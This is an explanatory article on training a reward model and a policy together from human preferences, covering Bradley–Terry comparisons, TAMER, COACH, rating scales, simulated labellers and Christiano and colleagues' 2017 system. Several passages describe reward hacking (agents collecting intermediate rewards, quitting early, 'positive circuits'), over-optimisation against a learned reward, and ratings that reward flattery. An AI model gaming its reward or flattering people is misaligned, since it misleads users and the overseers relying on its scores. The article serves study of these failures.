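# Learning a Reward and a Policy Together from Online Human Preferences

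## What is learned, and what online and offline mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a way to train an agent when nobody has written its goal as a formula. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict those judgements, and the agent trains to get high scores from that network. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to large language models. In one version, joint learning, the network and the agent keep learning at the same time. People's judgements of the agent's latest behaviour update the network, and the network's new scores change the agent's behaviour.

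### Reward, policy and return

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent interacts with an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and responds with an action. The environment then supplies a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, which in the systems discussed here is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, meaning the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return as

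$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A language model fits the same scheme in a simpler form. The prompt is the observation, the whole response can count as one action, and a single score arrives at the end.

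What an agent learns depends on the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple formula that roughly captures "clean" will often reward behaviour that leaves the table dirty. Such failures, known as reward hacking, are common even in games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

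People can sometimes avoid the problem by demonstrating the task, but not when they cannot do it themselves, as with a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. They can often still recognise good behaviour that they cannot perform or define. Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time.

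It is impractical for a person to give the reward directly, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and somebody would have to watch all of it. Instead, a network called a reward model learns from a small sample of human judgements and then scores everything else. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

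### From comparisons to scores

A judgement can take several forms, but the commonest is a comparison: a person sees two items and picks the better one. For robots and games the items are segments, short stretches of observations and actions that the person watches as clips. The reward model assigns a number $\hat r$ to every step, and the score of a segment is the sum over its steps. Something has to connect these scores to the choices people make, and nearly all of this research uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If segments A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

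$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve to predict who will win from the difference between two players' points. A gap of 1.0 here corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

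Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities match the recorded choices. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{(A,B)}\Big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\Big],$$

where $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the person chose A, the other way round if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, a person who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss, and a person who picks B adds 1.31. The surprising answer also pulls harder on the scores. The push on the gap is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, so it is 0.73 after a choice of B and only 0.27 after a choice of A.

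The same loss works for language models, with a prompt and a response in place of a segment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. To save reading time, they had people rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

Bradley–Terry overestimates how reliably people judge easy comparisons. Its predicted chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap between two scores widens, but real judges occasionally click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

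### The zero point is arbitrary

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the score of a $k$-step segment by $kc$. If both segments have $k$ steps, the factor $e^{kc}$ appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator, so it cancels. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 therefore give 0.73, as 1.2 and 0.2 do. The constant does not cancel when the segments differ in length. With $c = 0.1$, a 25-step segment gains 2.5 and a 50-step segment gains 5, which changes the difference between their scores.

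Equal-length comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies, however many are collected, so researchers have to set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that responses written by their human labellers averaged zero. With language models, people only compare responses to the same prompt, so the data leave a separate constant free for each prompt, as Chi and colleagues note.

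The reward's zero point doesn't affect the choice of policy if every episode (one run of the task from start to finish) lasts equally long, because adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every policy's return by the same amount. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant encourages it to keep the episode going and a negative one encourages it to stop, whatever people think of the behaviour. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though the stated reason was different. Ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals, without any human judgement, that falling matters to the task.

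Doubling the scores in the example to 2.4 and 0.4 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the size of the gap indicates how consistently people choose the higher-scoring option.

### Two meanings of "online"

In reinforcement learning, an online learner acts in its environment and learns from what happens, while an offline learner works from a fixed store of past behaviour. Learning from people raises the separate question of whether anyone is judging the policy's current behaviour. Researchers use "online" in both senses. Chi and colleagues do so within a single tutorial, where the chapter on online reinforcement learning is about an agent that runs its policy to gather experience, but "online" in the chapter on human feedback means that more preference data can still be collected.

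Two well-known papers use "offline" to mean different things, and a reader who assumes they mean the same thing can misread the results. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue and summarise text. In their "offline" case, people judged only text from the original model. The reward model learned from those judgements and then stayed fixed while it scored about two million new texts generated by the policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, call essentially that arrangement "online", because the policy generates new text. They reserve "offline" for methods that train the policy directly on a fixed set of compared responses.

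People can also keep answering queries while the policy generates no behaviour. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin (2023) drew queries from a fixed dataset of behaviour, selecting them as the reward model learned, and then trained a policy on stored data alone. This is a fourth combination, in which people give new judgements of old behaviour.

| Does the policy generate fresh behaviour during training? | Do new judgements arrive as learning proceeds? | Example |
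|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, of the fresh behaviour | Christiano and colleagues: people compare clips of an agent that is still learning |
| Yes | No | Ziegler and colleagues, "offline" case: the policy writes new text and a frozen reward model scores it |
| No | Yes, of stored behaviour | Shin: people answer queries about a fixed dataset |
| No | No | Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to fit a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model |

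Standard language-model training belongs in the second row. In the InstructGPT recipe, people's rankings train the reward model, which then stays frozen while the policy writes responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy therefore learns from new responses, but people don't judge them. Ouyang and colleagues add that the two stages can be repeated with new comparisons of responses from the current best policy, but most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The cost of human labels explains much of this. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes the problem as online by nature but offline in practice, because asking a person about every response is usually infeasible.

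The terms on-policy and off-policy are easy to confuse with online and offline. Data are on-policy if the current policy has just produced them. A learner that generates fresh text but also trains on text from earlier versions of itself is still online, as *BPO* (2024) points out, though part of its data is off-policy.

### How often people are asked again

Methods whose policy generates fresh behaviour differ mainly in how often the reward model receives new judgements. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran several schedules on the same Google language model, which makes their results a convenient reference. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, made the choices in place of people, in batches of 64.

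- **Offline reward learning.** All the choices concern responses from the starting model. The reward model learns from them, and only then does the policy train.
- **Periodic collection.** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, the researchers train a new reward model and a new policy on everything gathered so far, both from their original starting points. The new policy writes the responses for the next round. Over the 200,000 training prompts this comes to about eight rounds.
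- **Joint learning.** Each batch of 64 choices adjusts the existing reward model, which then adjusts the existing policy. The same prompts allow about 3,100 such updates.

The mathematical idealisation in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further. In its online procedure, the current policy generates two answers to one new prompt, an oracle picks the better, and the reward model and policy are both recomputed before the next comparison. Practical systems also fall between the named points. The "online" case of Ziegler and colleagues is close to joint learning, but with coarser steps. They kept collecting judgements of the current policy and retrained the reward model afresh 19 times during a run, without resetting the policy.

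### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training a policy on a reward model until the policy's behaviour gets worse even as its score keeps rising. It can happen because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, so raising the score also steers the policy towards behaviour that the model scores too highly.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true ones. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those. They then trained policies using the smaller models. The true score first rose and then declined as a policy moved further from its starting point. Larger sets of comparisons reduced the decline, but with fewer than about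 2,000 comparisons the smaller reward models did little better than chance.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons were used to train its reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures this movement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In its analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units. The proof assumes that the compared pairs are fixed without knowing which responses are good. Offline reward learning can meet that condition, but joint learning does not, because earlier judgements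 shape the behaviour that people see next.

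## What a human rating tells the learner

A reward model gives each piece of behaviour a fixed score, so fitting one to human ratings makes sense only if people judge by a standard that stays the same while the agent improves. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Some treat a rating as the reward itself, a number for the learner to predict. Others treat it as a comment on whether the agent has just done better or worse than usual, in which case an action that deserves praise early in training deserves none later.

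### Ratings as a reward to predict

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The method assumes that these ratings follow some function $H(s,a)$ of the situation and the action, and the agent fits an estimate $\hat H$ by regression. When a rating $h$ arrives, the agent adjusts $\hat H$ to reduce its prediction error. When no rating arrives, the agent leaves $\hat H$ unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped rating an agent that already does well.

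In fast tasks, the agent has usually acted several more times before a person can press a key to rate an action. TAMER therefore divides the credit for a rating among recent actions according to the probability that the person meant each one. Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a weak car rocks between two hills to build up speed. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds in this task, and Knox and Stone assumed that reaction times were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

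The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds up future rewards, it doesn't add up future ratings, because the trainer's rating already covers the long-term consequences. Someone who disapproves of a move in Tetris, for example, is thinking of the trouble it will cause several pieces later. This greedy rule also produces some exploration, since repeated disapproval eventually pushes an action's predicted rating below that of an alternative.

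People tend to give more praise than criticism, so a far-sighted agent, which adds up future ratings, can earn more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal and ending the episode. Knox and Stone identified this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and called it "positive circuits". It is another case of the arbitrary zero point problem, with the trainer's generosity acting as the positive constant. In a later article, Knox and Stone (2014) changed simple tasks so that they continued after the agent reached the goal. This reduced the problem and allowed the first successful far-sighted learning from human ratings.

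Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The strongest automatic methods cleared almost no lines by then, though they reached hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

That version used a linear model of hand-made features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network that reads the game screen, and fitted the network to each recent action separately with the loss

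$$w\,\big[\hat H(s,a)-h\big]^2,$$

where $w$ is the probability that the rating refers to that action. Their test was the Atari game Bowling, where they widened the delay window to between 0.2 and 4 seconds. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, and a narrower window gave worse results. The agent also stored every rating, about 1,000 in a 15-minute session, and kept relearning from the store between new ones. Nine people trained one agent each. On average the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did.

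Relearning from stored ratings assumes that a rating from the first minute still holds in the fifteenth. Knox and Stone had already suspected in 2009 that $H$ was "a moving target", because trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved, but they had not tested the idea.

### Ratings as comments on the current policy

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's ratings of an action depend on how the learner behaved earlier. The researchers asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. People rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, but the researchers had scripted every move. In the first two episodes, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green, a second saw it take a safe but slow detour,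 and a third saw it take the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, so all three groups rated the same first step. The average rating for that step was +9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the green, −18.3 from those who had seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

No fixed function of situation and action can produce that pattern. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that ratings instead resemble the advantage,

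$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from $s$ onwards. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that situation.

Suppose an action has a $Q$ of 5. Early in training the policy's average is 3, so the trainer rates the action +2. Later the policy nearly always chooses this action, so the average has risen to 5 and the rating is 0. A regression that minimises squared error on these two ratings learns +1, which is wrong both times. If the policy then discovers and adopts an action worth 8, the trainer rates the old one −3, though its consequences haven't changed.

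TAMER would ignore the 0 because it treats no feedback as missing data, but weak praise causes the same damage. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to teach it, with many rapid rewards, to stay still when it saw a ball and then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one reward for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the total the model had learned to predict, so the regression lowered the predicted value of staying below that of driving forward.

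Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. Each rating $f$ changes the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the step size. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero changes nothing. Many reinforcement learning systems train a second model, the critic, to estimate the advantage for this same update. In COACH the person does the critic's job. If ratings equal the advantage on average, the update climbs towards a local optimum of the expected return. Praise that fades as the agent improves does no damage, because by then the policy needs no further push.

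COACH can also apply a rating to a whole sequence of actions, by keeping a decaying record of recent actions. On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the weight of an ordinary rating halved with about every 0.45 seconds back in time, while a strong rating reached back over nearly the whole session. An early action therefore also receives the ratings given for later ones. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that the method still converges if ratings equal the advantage, because the advantages of later actions average to zero.

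The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three and failed on the two that built on earlier lessons. This is weak evidence, because the only trainer was a co-author who knew how COACH worked. The dog experiment is stronger evidence, but it supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people rated it −18.3. They may also have been judging it against the fast route they had asked for.

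In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft from screen images in 10 to 15 minutes. Like Warnell and colleagues, they reused stored ratings, but they multiplied each stored action's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for an outdated $V$, which is the same for every action in a given situation and so cancels from the expected update. It does not correct for an outdated $Q$, and $Q$ changes whenever the policy behaves differently after the action. The correction also assumes that the agent picks actions at random according to its probabilities, but Arumugam and colleagues had it always take the most likely action so that trainers could make sense of its behaviour.

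### Grading single segments

TAMER and COACH need somebody watching in real time. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the idea of a fixed reward but collected ratings of recorded segments, one at a time, on a scale such as "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good". The method discounts later rewards when it scores a segment, then rescales the scores so that the lowest-scoring rated segment gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If $\tilde R$ is the rescaled score and $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ are the boundaries of grade $i$, the model gives that grade the probability

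$$p_i=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-b_i)(\tilde R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R-b_j)(\tilde R-b_{j+1})}},$$

where a larger $k$ means a more reliable judge. The loss for a segment is $-\log p_i$ for the grade that the person chose. With five equally wide grades and $k=30$, a segment that scores 0.5 has a 62% chance of "ok", 19% each for "bad" and "good", and 0.5% for each extreme.

The boundaries between grades depend on how the person uses the scale. If someone puts 30 of 100 segments in the lowest grade, the lowest boundary goes halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest scores. A strict judge and a lenient one can therefore give different grades even if they agree on the order of the segments. But the method uses one set of boundaries for every rating collected so far, so it cannot adjust when a judge's standards rise during training.

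White and colleagues compared this method with learning from comparisons. With simulated judges, scales of five or six grades worked better than comparisons for a walking robot. For a four-legged robot, scales of two or three grades worked better than comparisons, and finer scales did worse. When one of the researchers rated a running robot, the Cheetah, scales of three to seven grades worked better than scales of two or eight.

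They also recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order, while the agent trained. Ratings did about as well as comparisons on the Cheetah and as well or better on a swimming robot. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally. But each comparison covers two clips, so people judged more clips a minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating (about 14). Because these participants could only rate clips as good or bad, the study could not show whether finer ratings from ordinary people convey more information.

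Later work has changed how the learner uses the grades. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that the loss treats the grades as unrelated categories and ignores their order, and adds a version that predicts the grade as a number. This overstates the problem, because the grades share one score and an ordered set of boundaries, so larger errors do produce a larger loss. For the segment above, the loss is 1.7 if the person says "good" and 5.3 if the person says "very good". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) replaces the category loss with a squared error based on ranking. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies the grades to the policy, adding a term that pushes it away from behaviour in every grade below the top, and most strongly from the worst grade.

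### The case for comparisons, and the reply

Comparisons remove much of the problem of shifting standards. When one person compares two actions taken from the same situation, $V$ is the same for both and cancels out. An action worth 5 beats one worth 4 by 1, whether the policy's average is 3 or 5. Two people who use a rating scale differently can also agree about which clip is better. But clips in real experiments often start from different situations, so the cancellation is only partial, and $Q$ still depends on what the policy does next. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues got better results from comparisons than from numerical scores.

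White and colleagues reply that a comparison carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the winner is. The person also can't report that both clips are bad, so an agent that has only behaved poorly can collect many comparisons without any sign of how far it is from the goal. Ratings provide that information. They also suit settings where people see one item at a time, such as a chatbot with a thumbs-up button, although thumbs-up ratings can also reward flattery.

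Ratings have less of an advantage in conveying strength of preference when there are many comparisons. People choose more consistently when the gap between two options is large, so the learner can infer strength from repeated or overlapping comparisons. A single rating provides some of that information immediately, which matters most when there are few judgements.

Ratings become less useful as the policy improves. Once most clips earn the same grade, another "good" adds little information, and the loss doesn't train the reward model to distinguish a good clip from a slightly better one. White and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest starting with ratings, which quickly show the agent roughly what the rater wants, then switching to comparisons for refinement. The proposal is sensible, but their experiments did not include it.

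### Asking for reasons

Asking raters for the reasons behind a comparison also gives the learner more information. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a system for collecting several kinds of feedback, including separate comparisons of a walking robot's speed, stride, torso height and other attributes. With a policy trained on these comparisons, the robot could lower its torso or speed up on request.

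Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people tag each preferred clip with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The task was to drive a simulated off-road vehicle to a goal around obstacles. From 350 queries, they trained one network to predict both the choice and the tags, then froze it and added its score to an ordinary task reward. They also tried a plain penalty on learned rewards that were large or changed abruptly from step to step. At the higher of two weights on the human reward, the results were:

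| Reward model trained on | Runs reaching the goal safely | Share of blind comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices greatly improved the ratings from the three blind judges. The penalty improved them more without asking people for anything extra, and adding reasons to the penalty did not raise the ratings further. At the lower weight, the combination had the best success rate, 78.3% against 75.0% for the penalty alone, but the judges again rated the two about equally. The tags may have helped largely by keeping a small dataset from producing an erratic reward.

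### Real people and simulated labellers

In most research on learning from comparisons in robots and games, a program replaces the human rater. The benchmark already has a hand-written reward, and the program picks whichever segment earned more. This is repeatable and cheaper than paying people, but it doesn't reproduce the errors people make when they tire, change their standards or misunderstand the task.

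In the Apple study *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) checked how much this matters. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. The reward model received labels in ten rounds of 100 pairs each. For the human version, 50 people judged every pair, and the majority answer became the label. People could also call a tie or say they could not tell. Collection ended after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. The table gives each policy's return as a fraction of what a policy trained on the hand-written reward earned at the same stage.

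| Stage of training | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While judgements arrived | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and simulated labels appear to work equally well while judgements are still being collected. After that, the policies train on a frozen reward model, and the models fitted to human labels are less useful for training, especially for standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to steer a policy that is already close to the goal. But some of the gap may come from how success is measured, because the same hand-written reward produced the simulated labels and scores the policies. If people had a slightly different idea of good standing, a policy that satisfied them would score lower.

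When people and the program labelled the same first batch of nearly random behaviour, the human labels produced better policies. The policy trained on human labels scored 0.87 for walking, against 0.69 for the one trained on simulated labels, and it also scored higher on the other two tasks. People and the program agreed on only 58% to 75% of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think the human labels did better because people often called a tie, which the program never did. Forcing a choice between two clips of nearly random movement can teach the reward model a distinction that has nothing to do with the task.

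Agreement among people was a poor indicator of the value of their labels. It rose from slight to moderate over training, shortly before the human-trained policies fell behind. Training only on the first-round pairs with the highest agreement gave 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.87 for a random selection.

Yuan and colleagues got more favourable results for human labels, using about 100 paid workers and fixed datasets of behaviour. Human labels produced higher average scores than simulated labels in all five Atari games tested, though the margin was small in three. In simulated driving, the average success rate was 71% with human labels, 63% with simulated labels and 70% with a reward that the researchers built by hand from eight factors. On standard robot-movement tasks, the result depended on the rest of the system. With one learning algorithm, human labels scored 51.9 and simulated labels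 74.8 when the reward model was a simple network, but human labels scored 71.8 and simulated labels 63.3 when it was a transformer.

Yuan and colleagues filtered out careless workers, and their judges saw the same stored behaviour regardless of their earlier answers. In the Apple experiment, each round of answers changed the policy, which changed the clips people saw in the next round.

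## How a reward model and a policy are trained together

Roboticists built small joint-learning systems before anyone combined the idea with deep networks. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes one for swarms of simple robots, where an engineer may recognise good group behaviour without knowing what each robot should do to produce it. A robot demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot fits a score to all the rankings so far, then searches for a policy that scores well and differs from those the expert has seen, and demonstrates it next.

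The score was a weighted sum. Software grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, measured the share of time a demonstration spent in each one, and learned a weight for each cluster from the rankings. Akrour and colleagues pointed out that a weight could rise early in training and fall later, because it reflected what set the better policies apart from the others seen so far. Even this simple reward was therefore non-stationary, meaning that its value for the same behaviour could change during training. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly, without a learned score.

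Later systems reduced the number of answers or made them easier to give. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each demonstration by estimating how much ranking it would help. With about 15 rankings, it matched a method that starts from an expert's own demonstration, both on Mountain Car and on choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short clips that began in the same situation. On Mountain Car, 50 carefully chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. *Programming by Feedback* (Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues, 2014) also allowed for users who were not fully competent judges. Akrour's and Wilson's experiments used programs in place of human experts, and their policies had at most a few hundred parameters.

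Christiano and colleagues applied this approach to deep networks in 2017, with real people answering many of the queries. They kept the short clips but let the two clips in a pair begin in different situations, so the method works even when nobody can reset the environment to a chosen state. Short clips also saved time. By their estimate, they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than 10 times as much human time.

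### Three processes running at once

The 2017 system has two learners, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that keep them up to date:

1. The policy acts in its environment. The current reward model scores every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person can choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell".
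3. The reward model trains on the collected answers, leaving out every "can't tell".

The first process sends behaviour to the second, the second sends answers to the third, and the third sends the reward model's new parameters back to the first. No process waits for another, so if nobody answers for an hour, the policy keeps training with the latest reward model, and the reward model keeps training on the answers it has. This is the main practical difference from COACH, in which the agent learns only while a trainer is giving feedback.

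In the Atari experiments, a training run lasted 50 million steps, and people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. Those clips contain at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the run, and the reward model scored the rest.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and those judging Atari were told to play the game for five minutes first. They were told to choose the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For example, an agent deserved no credit for having three lives left when another had fewer.

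That instruction is consistent with scoring a clip only on the steps inside it. People following it judge only what they see, whereas a TAMER trainer has to consider long-term consequences. The reinforcement learning algorithm works out which actions will lead to more of the behavior people prefer.

Atari games display the score on the screen, and the reward model could have learned to read it instead of learning from people's judgements. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the speedometer in the driving game Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. In the robot tasks, they dropped the usual penalty for using large forces because people can't see forces in a video.

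### Keeping the reward model steady

A policy can exploit any error in its reward model, and when the two are trained together, those errors change as the reward model is updated. Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards to the basic method after early experiments suggested they helped.

The researchers usually trained three reward networks instead of one. Each network learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. This sampling makes the networks differ most where the comparisons provide little information, and averaging their outputs reduces the influence of any one network's mistakes. To choose queries for each round, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied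 most.

The software rescales each network's rewards to a mean of 0 and a fixed standard deviation (1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari) before averaging them across networks. Otherwise, a network whose outputs varied ten times as much as another's would dominate the average. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes how much the rewards affect the policy at each update. With a fixed scale, Christiano and colleagues could reuse training settings that already worked with the games' own scores.

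An error in this step can stop training without any obvious sign. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes an eight-month attempt to rebuild the system. Mistakes in normalising the rewards and the screen images made every training run fail for a couple of months, although the reward model's accuracy at predicting comparisons looked fine. Correcting a separate error in how the reward model processed pairs of clips later broke training completely, again without changing the accuracy. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices well and still be useless for training a policy, so accuracy alone is a poor check on a joint system.

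The assumed 10% rate of random answers limits how much a careless click changes the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 6 points above another and the person clicks the worse one by mistake. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of almost 1, the maximum, and pushes the scores together. Under the modified model, the magnitude is only about 0.04, because a random click is the more likely explanation for the answer.

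The software also checks each network for memorisation throughout training. It holds out about 37% of the comparisons, the share that sampling with replacement leaves out on average, and adjusts a penalty on large parameters to keep the loss on these comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the ratio rises above 1.5, the network may be memorising individual answers, so the software raises the penalty. If the ratio falls below 1.1, the penalty may be limiting what the network learns, so the software lowers it. The Atari networks also used dropout, which discourages memorising by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

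The timing of the queries also matters. An untrained reward model gives meaningless scores, and a policy that trains on them may settle into bad behaviour and never recover. The reward model therefore started training first. For the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. For Atari, the first 500 comparisons used such clips, and the reward model made 200 passes through its data before the policy started to learn.

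After that, the rate of new queries declined in proportion to

$$\frac{c}{T+c},$$

where $T$ is the number of frames of training so far and $c$ is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. In an Atari game, the rate falls to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Early queries give the policy a usable reward from the start, and later ones correct the reward model as the agent reaches new situations. With human judges the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

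On Atari, Christiano and colleagues also discarded old comparisons, training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 so that new ones would keep enough influence as the total grew. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, they had dropped the first 2,500, including every comparison of the untrained policy. This keeps the reward model focused on the agent's current behavior, but it could also weaken what the model had learned about early mistakes, which they did not test.

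### Why the policy learns only from fresh behaviour

The reward model changes during training, so the same behaviour can score high at one point and low at another. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning, which had already worked in a form of imitation learning where the policy also trains against a changing network.

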